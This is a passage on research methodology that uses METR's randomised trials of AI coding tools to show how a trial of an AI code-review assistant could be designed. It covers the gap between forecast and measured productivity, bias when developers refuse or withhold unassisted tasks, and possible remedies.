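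A randomised trial by METR, a research organisation that measures AI capabilities, shows how wrong such impressions can be. The trial studied writing code, but its method also suits code review. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, recruited 16 developers who had worked on their projects for an average of five years. The developers listed 246 real tasks, and each task had an equal chance of being assigned to allow or forbid AI.

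| Effect of allowing AI on the time a task takes | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Developers' forecast before the tasks | 24% less |
| Economists' forecast | 39% less |
| Machine learning experts' forecast | 38% less |
| Developers' estimate afterwards | 20% less |
| Result of the trial | 19% more |

The 95% interval for the increase in time was 2% to 39%. The tools, mostly the Cursor editor with Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, are long out of date, so the slowdown is not a guide to current assistants. The gap between the believed and measured effects of AI on developers' speed is more likely to persist, because a developer who finishes a task with AI never sees how long it would have taken without it.

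The measured times were also self-reported, but developers only had to report how long each task had taken. The estimated effect came from comparing randomly chosen tasks. People can be reasonably good at reporting how long they spent on a task but poor at judging how much a tool changed that time. Reviewers' confidence calls for similar caution, since it was barely related to their success in *Looks Fine to Me*.

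Another feature of the design worth copying is that developers defined their tasks before the random draw, so AI could not affect the result by changing what counted as a task. In studies that count lines of code or pull requests, AI can raise the count just by writing longer code or splitting work into smaller pieces.

Before they knew whether they could use AI on a task, developers also forecast how long it would take. The researchers used these forecasts to adjust for difficulty. If the forecasts explain half of the variation in completion times within each arm, adjusting for them adds about as much precision as doubling the number of tasks. The company could have a senior engineer estimate the review time for each change before the trial.

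Finally, developers could choose not to use AI even on tasks randomly assigned to allow it. The trial therefore estimates the effect of having access to AI, which an employer can decide to give, rather than the effect of using it on every task.

### When people refuse to work without help

METR began a second experiment in August 2025 with newer tools and 57 developers, ten of them from the original trial. In February 2026 it announced that it would change the design. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) explain in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* that more and more developers were declining to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made recruitment harder.

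Some developers who did take part still avoided the unassisted arm. METR (2026) reports that 30% to 50% of the developers surveyed had withheld some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. Some were less likely to finish tasks that were randomly assigned to be done without AI, and one finished none of those tasks.

An invented example shows how this biases the result. Suppose half of a developer's tasks take 2 hours with or without AI, and the other half take 2 hours with AI and 6 hours without. AI cuts the average time from 4 hours to 2, a saving of 50%. If the developer withholds half of the tasks that AI speeds up, the unassisted average falls to 3 hours 20 minutes and the saving to 40%. If the developer withholds all of them, AI seems to save no time.

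Dropping a task after the draw can distort the result just as much. If the developer submits everything but abandons half of the 6-hour tasks assigned to be done without AI, the trial will again show a saving of 40%. Here the two arms no longer contain similar tasks, so the result isn't even correct for the tasks that remain.

In the second experiment, AI reduced completion time by an estimated 18% among the returning developers (95% interval from 38% less to 9% more) and 4% among the new ones (15% less to 9% more). METR thinks the true savings were probably larger, because the developers and tasks missing from the experiment were those expected to gain most from AI. However, some developers worked on something else while an AI agent was running, which made their times unreliable, and some said that the quality of their work differed between the arms.

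In a review trial, the company can choose the code changes, so engineers can't withhold the hard ones. But they can still refuse to take part, skip unassisted reviews or secretly consult another AI. Secret use would make the arms more alike and hide a benefit. If engineers resented working without the assistant and rushed those reviews, the assistant would look better than it is.

The company should therefore report every refusal and unfinished review, and work out how much they could change the result. Suppose engineers had skipped 10 of the 96 unassisted reviews of buggy code and found 48 bugs in the other 86. Unassisted recall would have been 50% if they had missed all ten remaining bugs, and about 60% if they had found them all. With assisted recall at 62.5%, the gain from assistance could be anywhere from about 2 to 12.5 percentage points, before allowing for chance.

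METR's proposed remedies include shorter, more intensive experiments with higher pay, so that developers tolerate working without AI. Another is to assign each developer to one arm for the whole experiment. This removes the temptation to withhold particular tasks, but it makes developers more likely to refuse to join and the estimate less precise.

A third remedy is to give everyone the same fixed task. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) did this in a pilot that compared two AI models, with no unassisted group. Participants were randomly assigned either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6 and had eight hours to make a program for training a model run faster. The Fable 5 group needed about 4.4 hours to reach the level that the Opus 4.6 group reached in eight, making it 1.8 times as fast.

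*Modelling variation in the METR uplift study*, a reanalysis of the original trial, argues that nobody is likely to repeat its comparison with unaided developers now that AI tools are so widespread, and that researchers should get more out of the older data. For code review, some unassisted work may still be possible, since the invented trial needs only about four hours of it from each engineer. If engineers refuse even that, the company could compare a new assistant with the one they already use. But that comparison could not show whether both assistants led engineers to overlook bugs they would have found alone.
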